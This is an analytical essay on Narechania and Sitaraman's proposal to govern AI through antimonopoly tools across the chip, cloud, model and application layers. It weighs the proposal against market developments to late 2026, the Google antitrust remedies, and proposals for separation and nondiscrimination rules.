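# Narechania and Sitaraman's Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence

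## The article and its map of the AI industry

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* is a 2024 article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* by the law professors Tejas Narechania of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt University. They argue that governments should regulate AI partly through the structure of its markets, meaning who owns the chips, data centres and models, and on what terms everyone else can use them. Most legal writing on AI had dealt with what the systems do, such as making biased decisions or false statements. Narechania and Sitaraman thought it had largely neglected the supply chain behind those systems.

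Both authors studied older regulated industries before turning to AI. Sitaraman co-wrote a 2022 textbook on the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law), the rules that American governments have long applied to railroads, telephone companies, electricity suppliers and other businesses that much of the economy depends on and that tend to have few competitors. Narechania had written on internet regulation and, in 2022, on machine learning as a monopoly problem. Together they propose what they call antimonopoly tools, policies that address the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopoly and oligopoly (a market with a few dominant firms). These tools include antitrust law, but the authors place more emphasis on NPU law, industrial policy, publicly provided services and cooperatives.

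Narechania and Sitaraman say they do not try to solve every problem with AI or offer a complete scheme for governing it. They also do not choose a legal route for adopting their tools. Courts might apply some of them through the common law, agencies might write some into rules under existing statutes, and legislators could enact any of them. They think their map of the industry is useful even to people who don't care about competition policy, since anyone who wants less biased software still has to decide which firm in the chain to regulate. They believe theirs is the first account in the legal literature to cover the whole chain, from chips to applications.

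### From draft to publication

Narechania and Sitaraman circulated a draft under the same title in October 2023. The final version is dated 2024, and one of its footnotes cites an answer ChatGPT gave on November 5 of that year, so they were still revising it late in the year. Most of the market figures are the same as in the draft.

The best-known change is in the abstract. In the draft, parts of the AI supply chain "are already monopolistic or oligopolistic". In the published abstract, they "are highly concentrated". This softening is limited, since the published introduction still has "monopolistic or oligopolistic" and the conclusion still calls aspects of the industry "already a monopoly or oligopoly". The treatment of antitrust law changed more substantially. The draft presents rules set in advance as "superior tools" to case-by-case enforcement, but by 2024 the authors call them essential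 tools and "important complements" to it.

The 2023 draft already had a section on cooperatives. Open-source AI had only one paragraph in the draft, but it has its own section in the 2024 article. It also appears among the article's main lessons, where the authors doubt that freely available models will break up the oligopoly. They cut the draft's section on licensing AI firms and restricting entry to the market, as well as its argument that AI could squeeze middle-class workers out of their jobs.

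One quieter move affects the map itself. The authors originally discussed the advantage that user data gives to early leaders as one of the harms of concentration. In the published article it is part of the description of the model market, as a cause. (The draft also credits this idea to "one scholar", who turns out in the final version to be "one of us", Narechania.)

### Four layers

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain, which people in the industry call the AI stack, into four layers: hardware, cloud, models and applications. They illustrate it with a request that one of them made to ChatGPT for a joke about AI. ChatGPT, the application that the customer sees, passes the request to GPT-4, the model that produces the reply. GPT-4 runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Azure's computers use chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.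 TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the ones that can print the smallest circuits.

**Hardware.** AI relies mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for images that are good at doing many calculations at once. Press reports put Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs at between 80 and 95 percent as of 2023. In 2022, TSMC had 58.5 percent of chip fabrication and Samsung had 15.8 percent. Those figures cover all chips. Narechania and Sitaraman name only these two companies as manufacturers of the most advanced ones, so a designer of AI chips has even fewer choices than TSMC's share suggests. ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, has no competitors in its market and charges up to $200 million per machine.

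Buying the chips was expensive too. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that Microsoft might have needed more than 20,000 eight-chip servers to offer ChatGPT to all users of its search engine, Bing. At $200,000 per server, that comes to $4 billion. The largest customers were already looking for alternatives, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had all designed their own chips. Nvidia, meanwhile, had started to sell cloud services. The authors took these moves as tentative signs of vertical integration, in which one firm operates in two or more layers. They left open whether integration between chips and cloud would do more good than harm.

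**Cloud.** A cloud provider rents out computers that sit in its own warehouses. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had more than 30 percent of this market, or close to 40 percent by some counts. Azure had nearly 20 percent, and Google Cloud had less. These figures rest on data from 2021, though the article's map as a whole is best read as a picture of 2023.

The model layer has three sublayers: data, models and access. The data sublayer includes text, images and records, as well as the labour of cleaning and labelling them. Some data is free to download, and some is very expensive. Narechania and Sitaraman describe Google's $2.1 billion purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, as partly a purchase of health data. Developers use the data to train foundation models, which are large models that many different applications can build on. The access sublayer covers how outsiders use the finished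 model. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on computers under its control and let other firms send requests through an application programming interface (API), while Meta let people download LLaMA 2 and run it themselves.

The authors gave no market shares for the model layer. They could point to existing concentration in chips and cloud, but for models they mostly predicted it from costs and barriers to entry. They expected that "only one or a few foundation models" would emerge for each class of application, at least in some fields, and that companies present throughout the stack would probably control much of the market. Their main example was Google, which had its own chips, cloud, data, models and applications. Microsoft had reached a similar position through its investment in OpenAI.

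Narechania and Sitaraman saw a boom in the applications layer, with new products appearing all the time. Some, like ChatGPT, came from the owner of the underlying model. Independent developers made others by paying for access to a closed model or building on a downloadable one. Answering millions of queries takes a lot of computing, even though each one costs little, so a small developer that succeeds soon becomes a large customer of the layers below.

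### Why the authors expect few suppliers

Narechania and Sitaraman start their account of the cloud with the cost of construction. Congressional investigators recorded a description of it as "bigger than building a cellular network". Customers also find it hard to leave. A firm that changes provider may have to rework its software and hire people who know the new system, and some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch. Providers sometimes also charge egress fees for taking data out. Cloud services have network effects as well, meaning that they become more attractive as more people use them. Developers write software for the cloud with the most users, and that software attracts more users. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, similarly found in October 2023 that the cloud infrastructure market was not working well.

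The authors also describe a data feedback loop for models. The first product on the market attracts users, whose queries are fresh, relevant training material that no rival has. Training the model on these queries improves its answers, which brings more users, who supply more data. Narechania had described this loop in *Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly*, a 2022 article in the *Iowa Law Review*, and Narechania and Sitaraman quote its warning that such models "may gain an insurmountable lead". The argument is strongest for a model that keeps learning from its use. Having more users helps much less if the developer trains the model once, on text that anyone can download.

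The title of that 2022 article refers to a concept from economics. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Let C(q) be the total cost of answering q queries. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide the queries between them,

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2).

In an invented example, training a model costs $100 million and answering each query costs one cent. If customers send 10 billion queries, a single firm spends $100 million on training and $100 million on answers, or two cents per query. If two firms split the market evenly, each spends $100 million on training its own model and $50 million on answers. Together they spend $300 million, or three cents per query, because they have trained two models to do the same job.

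The condition settles little by itself. In the same example, answering one trillion queries costs $10 billion, and a second training run adds only about 1 percent to the total. The market still meets the definition, but the saving from having one supplier is so small that a little competition on price or quality could easily be worth more. The importance of that saving depends on how large the training bill is relative to the market. The condition also assumes that the firms sell the same thing, whereas real developers compete to make a better model.

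Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, start from the same cost structure but divide the model market by capability. High training costs, low running costs and limited supplies of data, talent and computing power push the market for the most capable models, the frontier, towards natural monopoly. For somewhat less capable models, they expected competition to be "quite intense", with many free models, and saw less need for competition policy. In mid-2023 they judged OpenAI the clear leader and Google DeepMind the second player, and listed Anthropic as another contender, with significant funding from Google's parent company, Alphabet.

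Narechania and Sitaraman do not separate frontier models from older ones in their model layer. The distinction matters because a monopoly at the frontier gives its owner a great deal of power over customers if they need the best model to keep up with their own rivals, but only limited power if most of them are happy with a model that is six months out of date.

### The map in late 2026

Later accounts support the lower layers of the map. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from early 2025, Sitaraman still described ASML as the only maker of the necessary lithography equipment, TSMC and Nvidia as dominant, and the cloud as an oligopoly of the same three firms. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) considers Nvidia's position as strategic as that of the big technology companies. Sitaraman and Marciniak judge the firms' positions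 but offer no new measurements, so their accounts do not show whether the chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves have reduced Nvidia's 80 to 95 percent share.

The cost of entry has not come down either. In 2023, Narechania and Sitaraman illustrated the expense of AI with the $25 million worth of Nvidia chips that Meta used to train one of its models. Marciniak cites 2025 reports from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, and from Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that leading models are becoming more expensive. Such costs favour firms that can pay for large projects themselves or reserve scarce computing capacity years ahead. The prediction about capital costs has held, though costs alone do not show how the firms divide the market.

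The model layer has matched expectations less closely. In a post in early 2025, Sitaraman called it "more competitive" than the layers below, but added that even the newer firms were "well-resourced juggernauts". The same post describes the launch of a model by DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, that matched or beat the American leaders' models with a fraction of the resources. That counts against the idea that only the firms with the largest budgets can compete near the front. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the front. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind.

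This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the data feedback loop. OpenAI had the first hit product and by far the most attention in 2023. If user data gave an early leader an insurmountable advantage, Anthropic and Google should not have caught up. The loop may still help a little, and it may matter more for products that learn continuously from their users, but it has not kept competitors from reaching the frontier. Narechania and Sitaraman's forecast of "one or a few" models has held only in its weaker form, since there are a few rather than one. Google has kept the strong position they predicted for it. Anthropic's rise fits their picture less well, since it was a much smaller firm in 2023 and had far less reach across the stack than Google.

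Vipra and Korinek forecast the market behind the frontier well. Customers who can wait some months can download strong models and run them themselves, which should limit what the leading firms can charge for performance below the frontier. No single firm has taken over at the frontier.

The market could still end up with a single developer. In the invented example, enough queries can pay for more than one training run, but the cost of training may grow too. Marciniak describes a second feedback loop, driven by money rather than the data in Narechania's. Computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance the next round of infrastructure. If that loop is strong, a developer that falls behind will find it increasingly hard to catch up. Nobody knows yet whether customers will spend enough to support three developers at the frontier.

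The authors' wider argument does not depend on how competitive the market for models is. Marciniak points out that several rival models may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform, so customers have less variety than they seem to. The same applies to applications, which Sitaraman described as competitive "at least at the moment". A company that owns an operating system, a search engine or a popular office program can put its own model in front of users without winning them over one by one. Competition among models has been stronger than the authors expected, but a developer without its own chips and data centres must still buy computing power from the concentrated layers below.

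## Why the authors want rules before harm occurs

A model developer that rents computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft is often renting from a competitor, since all three also sell AI products. Narechania and Sitaraman's case for regulation starts from that dependence. A firm with power in one layer can overcharge its customers there and use that power to win business in other layers. The authors expect AI companies to repeat the abuses of earlier platforms such as railways, operating systems and search engines. Their examples include both past events and predictions.

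### How power in one layer causes harm in another

The best evidence on supply concerns TSMC. Narechania and Sitaraman cite press reports that the company put Apple's orders ahead of networking and PC chips during the shortages around 2021. Apple had also reportedly taken all of TSMC's capacity for 5-nanometre chips, then the most advanced. Such a supplier can decide who gets to build a product. Still, favouring the largest customer in a shortage is ordinary business and not necessarily an abuse. The authors saw no clear sign that ASML had overcharged or refused anyone.

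Narechania and Sitaraman take their evidence on prices from the cloud, where AWS could earn margins of about 30 percent. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2021 that the top 50 public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own computers instead of renting. Most keep renting, which the authors attribute to lock-in. Multi-year contracts add to the cost of switching. A high margin alone doesn't prove market power, since customers may be paying for convenience.

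Narechania and Sitaraman warn about self-preferencing, in which a platform treats its own products better than those of rivals that depend on it, but most of their examples are hypothetical. A model developer could charge outside firms more than its own application team, or give its team the newest model first. Bing might answer a question about weekend plans by recommending Call of Duty, a video game that Microsoft owns. The closest real examples are a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it, and Microsoft's threat that year to cut off search companies that used search data licensed from Microsoft to train their own AI.

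Several software firms have complained that AWS copied their products and sold its own versions. In 2019, AWS released DocumentDB, which the authors describe as based on the open-source database MongoDB. The authors fear that model developers will copy successful applications in the same way. Customers may gain from a cheaper copy at first, but investors may stop funding products that a platform is likely to copy. Venture capitalists call such a market a "kill zone", and economists have modelled how one could arise. A dominant firm can also buy a possible rival before it grows. The authors cite research on such purchases in technology generally, but give no example of one in AI.

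Concentration also creates single points of failure. A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips, and a failure at one cloud provider could shut down dozens of AI applications with no easy way to restart them elsewhere. If many hospitals relied on one diagnostic model, they would all repeat its mistakes. The authors also expect concentration to widen economic inequality, because a small number of firms in a few countries would collect most of the profits, and their owners would gain political influence. The inequality argument is less specific to market structure, because AI could also widen inequality in a competitive market if it replaced many workers.

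### Why antitrust suits may not be enough

Antitrust law already covers many of these practices, and Narechania and Sitaraman don't want to abandon it. They agree with the law professor Tim Wu that large cases have deterred other firms from similar conduct. But they worry that the Supreme Court has narrowed the most relevant doctrines so much that plaintiffs in AI cases would struggle to win.

In predatory pricing, for example, a firm sells below cost until a competitor leaves the market, then raises its prices. Under *Brooke Group* (1993), the plaintiff must show that the firm was likely to recoup its losses. If a cloud provider loses $2 billion by undercutting a new entrant, the entrant must persuade a court that the provider could later charge enough, for long enough, to earn back more than that. An entrant that sues early can only forecast those later prices, but it may be out of business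 by the time it can observe them. Judges must also distinguish predation from ordinary growth, since start-ups often sell at a loss to attract users.

In a price squeeze, a firm charges its rivals a high price for something they need while selling its own finished product cheaply. In the leading case, *linkLine* (2009), AT&T sold wholesale access to its DSL lines to other internet providers and also sold internet service directly to the public. The providers complained that the gap between AT&T's wholesale and retail prices was too small for them to compete. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them wholesale access, and therefore no duty to offer it at a price that let them make money. A model developer could use the same defence against an application maker that depends on its API.

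The essential facilities doctrine would help such firms more, if courts accepted it. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court required a plaintiff to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor access.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

Narechania and Sitaraman think that cloud infrastructure, data and foundation models could qualify as essential facilities, since most businesses can't afford to duplicate them. But in *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court neither recognised nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, and it warned that forced sharing could discourage firms from investing in such facilities. The doctrine also requires a monopolist, and neither the cloud nor the model market has one, so a firm that one supplier turns away can usually go to another.

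Congress could change these doctrines. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article on suppliers that refuse to deal with AI companies, proposes amending the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. An amendment might make cases easier to win but would not make them much faster.

Narechania and Sitaraman object to relying on lawsuits largely because they are slow. Enforcers sue after the harm has begun, and by the time they win, network effects and lock-in may have made it impossible to restore the old market. Enforcers also have limited staff and must bring a separate case against each firm. A developer could sue, but it may be afraid to upset the company that supplies its cloud or model. Judges have little expertise in new technology, and precedents are hard to revise. The authors think an agency can consult the public, hear from more of the industry and write different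 rules for different situations. This comparison is rather generous to agencies. Companies can challenge agency rules in court for years, and the corporate lobbying that worries the authors affects regulators too.

### What happened in the Google cases

Two federal cases against Google offer a test of these claims. The Justice Department won both, but neither judge broke up the company. The department sued over search in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta found on August 5, 2024, that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. It sued over advertising technology in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema found on April 17, 2025, that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets.

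Mehta issued the search remedies on September 2, 2025. He let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying other companies to feature its search engine, as long as the deals were not exclusive, but required it to share some user data with qualified competitors. Mehta wrote that AI companies such as OpenAI had made the market more competitive. MacCarthy (2025), in *The Limits of Antitrust Remedies in the Google Search Case*, took the decision as a sign that antitrust is a poor way to structure markets in the public interest.

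Brinkema ruled on the advertising remedies exactly a year later. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, its exchange for advertising space, and possibly DFP, the software that publishers use to manage that space. Brinkema rejected these proposals in a two-page order, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that DFP must now work with rival exchanges as well as it does with AdX and share real-time data with them. Google's main tool for advertisers may no longer favour the company's own exchange by default. These duties last six years, while the government had asked for fifteen. The European Commission also considered this conduct and thought that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the problem, according to Constantin's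 *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026).

The cases support the authors' point about delay. Nearly five years passed between the complaint and the remedy in the search case, and more than three and a half in the advertising case. Neither dispute is over. The Justice Department and Google have both appealed in the search case, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. A group of states also wants the appeals court to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the argument in their brief that, without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

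The cases give the authors less support on whether plaintiffs can win at all. The government won the search case over Google's distribution agreements, and the advertising case over how Google tied its products together and designed them to exclude rivals, as Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains. It did not need to revive any of the narrowed doctrines. A cloud provider that forced customers to take its own model, or paid software companies to exclude other models, might lose in the same way. The doctrines are a bigger obstacle when a firm simply refuses to sell, or sets a price at which its rivals can't compete.

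The government has done much worse with breakups, failing in all three attempts against large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third was the Federal Trade Commission's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which Judge James Boasberg rejected in November 2025. By then, TikTok had transformed the market, and Boasberg found that the commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly. Supporters of early rules can take this as a warning about waiting, though sceptics can take it as evidence that new competition arrives without such rules.

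Observers disagree about who is to blame for the mild Google remedies. The antimonopoly campaigner Barry Lynn accused the judges of cowardice in an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup*. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, blamed the enforcers. Google had argued that separating its systems would be extremely difficult, and the government lacked the engineering evidence to rebut it. If Kshirsagar is right, the lack of expertise is partly a staffing problem, which enforcers could fix without a new regulatory regime.

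The judges may also have been right. Zhu (2025), in a paper published by a technology industry association, argued that the government's proposed search remedies would do net harm even if they stopped the illegal conduct, and stressed how much technology companies compete through research and free products. Brinkema thought that a sale would be complex, that the plaintiffs had not secured a buyer and that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. A court can revise conduct rules as the market changes, but it can't easily reverse a breakup. This is a good reason for caution if AI is going to weaken Google. It is a much weaker one if Google, already among the leading model developers, can use its strength in AI to keep its old markets and gain new ones.

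Brinkema's remedies are close to what Narechania and Sitaraman propose. She ordered interoperability and equal treatment, two standard tools of NPU law. But her order came after a long trial, binds one company and expires in six years. A rule made in advance could cover every firm in the same position from the start, though regulators would have to write it without the detailed evidence the trial produced.

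### Is AI moving too fast to regulate?

Regulators learn slowly, so their rules may be out of date when they take effect, or may fix in place an arrangement that engineers are about to abandon. Scholars call this the pacing problem, and Britain's security minister warned of it in 2023.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not. Advanced chips and data centres remain expensive however good the models become. The authors also argue against waiting, citing the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Governments know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, but by the time they know enough, the companies behind it are so entrenched that regulation is practically impossible.

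Narechania and Sitaraman's reply to objectors is more convincing for chips and cloud than for the less settled market in models. The dilemma also includes the objectors' own worry, that too little is known early on. The authors partly accept this. They would not yet bar firms from owning both chips and cloud services, because they don't know whether the combination is beneficial. They would still consider nondiscrimination and interoperability rules there, because these are easier to reverse.

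### Would regulation slow innovation?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which developers are free to try new things without asking for approval and the law deals with harms when they appear. In a 2018 article that Narechania and Sitaraman quote, Andrea O'Sullivan and Thierer wrote that under such a policy "humanity can best extract all of the opportunities and benefits" that AI technologies promise. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, took a related position in comments to the Justice Department, saying competition law should stay grounded in established precedent and evidence.

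The authors answer that dominant platforms can hold back innovation too, by copying the products of firms that depend on them or pushing those firms out. Their main example is the early internet. American regulators limited how far companies that carried internet traffic could favour their own services, and the authors credit those rules with helping internet applications grow exceptionally fast.

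Thierer and Narechania and Sitaraman are partly talking about different kinds of regulation. Thierer's concern is strongest when developers need approval before releasing a product. A rule that makes a cloud provider serve everyone on equal terms places no requirements on small developers, and it means they don't need a rival's permission. But Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments could also license all users of clouds or models to keep out bad actors. They admit that such requirements might raise barriers to entry, which is close to Thierer's point.

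The internet example is also limited because telephone companies had already built much of the network that early internet services used, whereas AI companies are still building their data centres. If they must share new capacity on a regulator's terms, they may build less of it, as the Supreme Court warned in *Trinko*. How much less would depend on the price the regulator allowed.

### Could open-source models supply the competition?

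Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that openly available models help combat market concentration and distribute power. Hugging Face, GitHub and other organisations told European lawmakers that open-source development lets new entrants and smaller companies compete. A start-up can download a model that cost millions of dollars to train, then adapt it for very little money.

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open AI models are enough to protect competition. "Open" covers a range of arrangements, and some licences protect the developer from competition. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million users to get its approval. Free models also don't reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing. Companies that use them still have to rent computing power, so a cloud provider can favour its own products over theirs, as the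 authors think Amazon did with DocumentDB. Finally, a large company can use openness to extend its power. Google's Android is open source, yet Google and Apple still dominate mobile operating systems.

The authors' history is somewhat selective. They note that Linux, a free operating system, never seriously challenged Windows on personal computers, but Linux runs most cloud servers. Customers can also move an open model between cloud providers, which weakens any single provider's hold on its customers. But every copy needs chips, so a successful free model may bring Nvidia and the cloud providers more business.

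## How each proposed tool would work

American governments never applied utility rules to every concentrated industry, so the plan depends partly on which AI businesses count as utilities. In the October blog post *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) argues that lawmakers have always decided this by analogy, without a fixed checklist. Utilities tend to be inputs to many other activities. They usually sell services, which customers can't resell, and factors such as natural monopoly, network effects or switching costs limit competition between them.

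Cloud computing fits this description well. Businesses of all kinds need it, rent it, and find it hard to leave. Access to a model through an API is similar, though several developers compete to sell it. Chips fit less well, because Nvidia's customers buy goods they can resell.

### Structural separation

Structural separation bars a firm in one line of business from owning or operating in another. Narechania and Sitaraman take as their model the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying the goods, other than timber, of companies in which they had a stake. Without this rule, a railroad that owned a coal mine could give its coal the best wagons and the lowest rates.

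For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could sell computing power, but they could not also own the models and applications that run on it. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini. The authors leave open whether chips and cloud work better together. If regulators decide they do, one company could own both, and Google could keep designing chips for its own data centres.

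Narechania and Sitaraman argue that separation is easy to enforce because the regulator only has to check whether a company has entered a forbidden business, not audit how it treats thousands of customers. But lawmakers must still define ownership. In 1909, the Supreme Court read the Hepburn Act so narrowly that railroads could go on carrying coal from companies whose shares they owned. The same gap would badly weaken an AI rule. As Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) note in *AI Neutrality*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have also each invested billions in OpenAI.

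Asad Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre that Sitaraman heads. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. He wants Congress to have the plan ready in case a collapse in AI investment creates an opening for reform. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, the law would split AI software from data centres but let the separated companies do business with each other. Representative Pramila Jayapal has since proposed a similar split, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Contracts between the separated companies could bring back some of the old favouritism. A contract made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider for several years, and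 a ban on ownership alone would not prevent such an arrangement.

Two economic models from 2026 lead their authors to doubt breakups. In Besanson (2026), *The Inference Bottleneck*, a single provider sells model access to a group of identical application makers and competes with them through its own application. Consumers choose among the applications by a standard formula (logit demand), in which a better or cheaper product gains market share smoothly. The provider can win customers by giving its rivals slower or less reliable service, but some rivals will then leave and stop paying for access. It discriminates when

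α m S (1 − S + s) > p ρ η / q.

The left side is the gain from taking customers. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model (α), the provider's profit margin on its own application (m), and the market shares of that application (S) and of each rival (s). The right side is the lost revenue, which depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly entry responds to quality (η), and the quality that rivals receive (q). A provider that makes most of its money by selling access has little reason to drive its customers away.

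Besanson calls separation a "last resort" because it would destroy economies of scope, the savings from running both businesses in one company, but the baseline calculation sets those savings to zero. The ranking is therefore a judgment, not a result of the model. The company figures are also unreliable. Besanson reports a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the values listed for Google can't produce a gap above 0.1 in the paper's formula. The model includes only one provider, so a badly treated customer has fewer alternatives than in the real market.

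Zhang and Zhang argue in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) that the parts of a broken-up AI company might consolidate again. They simulate four competing model developers that learn from their users' feedback. The outcome depends on the ratio between how efficiently firms turn usage into useful data and how fast that data loses its value. When the ratio is below about 1.5, a firm that starts with 10 percent more data loses its lead, and the four end up about equal. When it is higher, the leader takes the whole market.

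This is a reasonable objection to splitting one model developer into several, but it has little bearing on separating cloud companies from model developers, which would remove a conflict of interest even if only one developer survived. The rise of Anthropic and Google after OpenAI's early lead also suggests that the ratio has so far been below the threshold. Zhang and Zhang would rather make leaders share user feedback with their rivals, which is closer to an interoperability rule.

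### Nondiscrimination and posted prices

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company stay in both businesses but requires it to treat its own affiliates and outside customers alike. Railroads and telephone companies had to file their prices with regulators, publish them and charge everyone the published prices. Without the pricing duty, a company could evade its duty to serve by charging unwelcome customers more than they could pay.

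Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such rules throughout the stack. Chip designers and manufacturers might have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud providers might have to serve any customer at uniform, public prices, and sellers of data and foundation models might have similar duties. There is some evidence of unequal treatment in the cloud. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud provider gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips to supply a model developer that was its partner.

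Ramzanali and Rajan develop the nondiscrimination rule for models. A developer that sells access through an API could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers, or between them and its own products, in access, speed, price or quality. It could still offer different tiers of service and refuse customers over crime, fraud, security risks or the AI efforts of hostile countries.

Their main case is Windsurf, a coding application whose default model was based on Anthropic's Claude. On May 5, 2025, press reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf, and the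 sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest.

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The rule would probably have protected an independent start-up, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main competitor was not "similarly situated" to its other customers. Anthropic also said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. When computing power is scarce, a regulator must decide which customers get it first, as well as who may buy it. The case shows how quickly a supplier can damage an application maker, even one that offers its users other models.

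Neutrality rules are harder to enforce than separation because regulators must monitor conduct or rely on complaints from companies that may fear their supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman call the rules potentially second-best for this reason. Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, puts neutrality rules first and separation second, only "if necessary". Besanson suggests that an auditor check service quality by sending identical requests through a developer's own application and its public API, at the same time of day and over several months, then comparing speed and errors. The comparison would be rough because the application may use extra software that the API doesn't include.

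Public prices could also discourage discounts, because there are only three large cloud providers and each can quickly see and match the others' discounts.

Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the rule. They expect a Federal Trade Commission rule to end up in court, and they share Narechania and Sitaraman's doubts about antitrust suits. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) repeat the proposal in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new agency to supply the missing expertise.

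### Why an equal price may not be enough

Suppose a cloud company spends $4 to provide a unit of computing and sells it for $10. A buyer can spend another $3 to turn that unit into a product that sells for $12. The cloud company also makes this product.

| Per unit | Independent rival | Integrated cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of finished product | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of cloud unit | 10 | 4 |
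| Other costs | 3 | 3 |
| Profit | −1 | 5 |

Now a regulator orders the cloud company to charge its own application division 10 as well. That division also reports a loss of 1, but the cloud division earns 6 on the same unit, so the company still makes 5. The charge only moves money between the company's divisions. The rival has no cloud division to make up its loss, and after *linkLine* it probably has no antitrust claim either.

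A regulator could go further and require the company's retail price to cover its posted cloud price and its other costs. Telephone regulators called this an imputation test. In this example, the company would have to raise the product's price to 13 or cut the cloud price to 9. At 9, it would earn 5 by supplying the rival, the same as it earns on its own product. The squeeze is therefore profitable mainly if the rival's exit lets the company charge more later. The test requires reliable accounts, but an integrated company can try to book application costs as cloud costs.

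Separation removes the reason for the squeeze. A cloud company with no application of its own earns nothing by driving application makers out of business. If none of them can cover their costs at its price of 10, the cloud company must lower that price or wait for the price of the finished product to rise.

A cloud monopolist separated from its application business can still overcharge all application makers equally. If consumers would pay 20 for the finished product and application makers have other costs of 3, the monopolist could charge them up to 17 and leave them with no profit. A rate cap of 5 would let competing application makers sell the product for about 8. Because separation alone doesn't prevent overcharging, Narechania and Sitaraman treat separation and rules on access and price as complements. A separated company might also favour some customers over others.

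The hard part of a price cap is setting its level. Regulators have traditionally allowed a reasonable return on investment, but if they count the cost of electricity and staff and not the data centre, the cap could stop companies from building more. Besanson advises against basing prices on costs because it would reduce innovation. A cap is also less necessary where several providers compete. In the cloud market, it makes more sense as a response to persistent overcharging than as a first step.

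### Interoperability

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest duties for AI similar to those imposed on telephone companies. Those companies once had to connect their networks so that customers of a small company could call everyone else, and later rules let people keep their numbers when they changed providers. If cloud systems worked together, a developer could train a model with one provider and run it with another. A common API would let an application switch from OpenAI's model to Google's without a rewrite.

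A common API is the easiest of these to imagine, and Besanson notes that companies already use software that routes requests among several developers' models. Switching models would still take some work, because models respond differently to the same instructions and the application maker would have to retest the product. Cloud services are harder to standardise because providers increasingly offer specialised chips and software, and a strict standard could hold back these improvements or fail to cover them.

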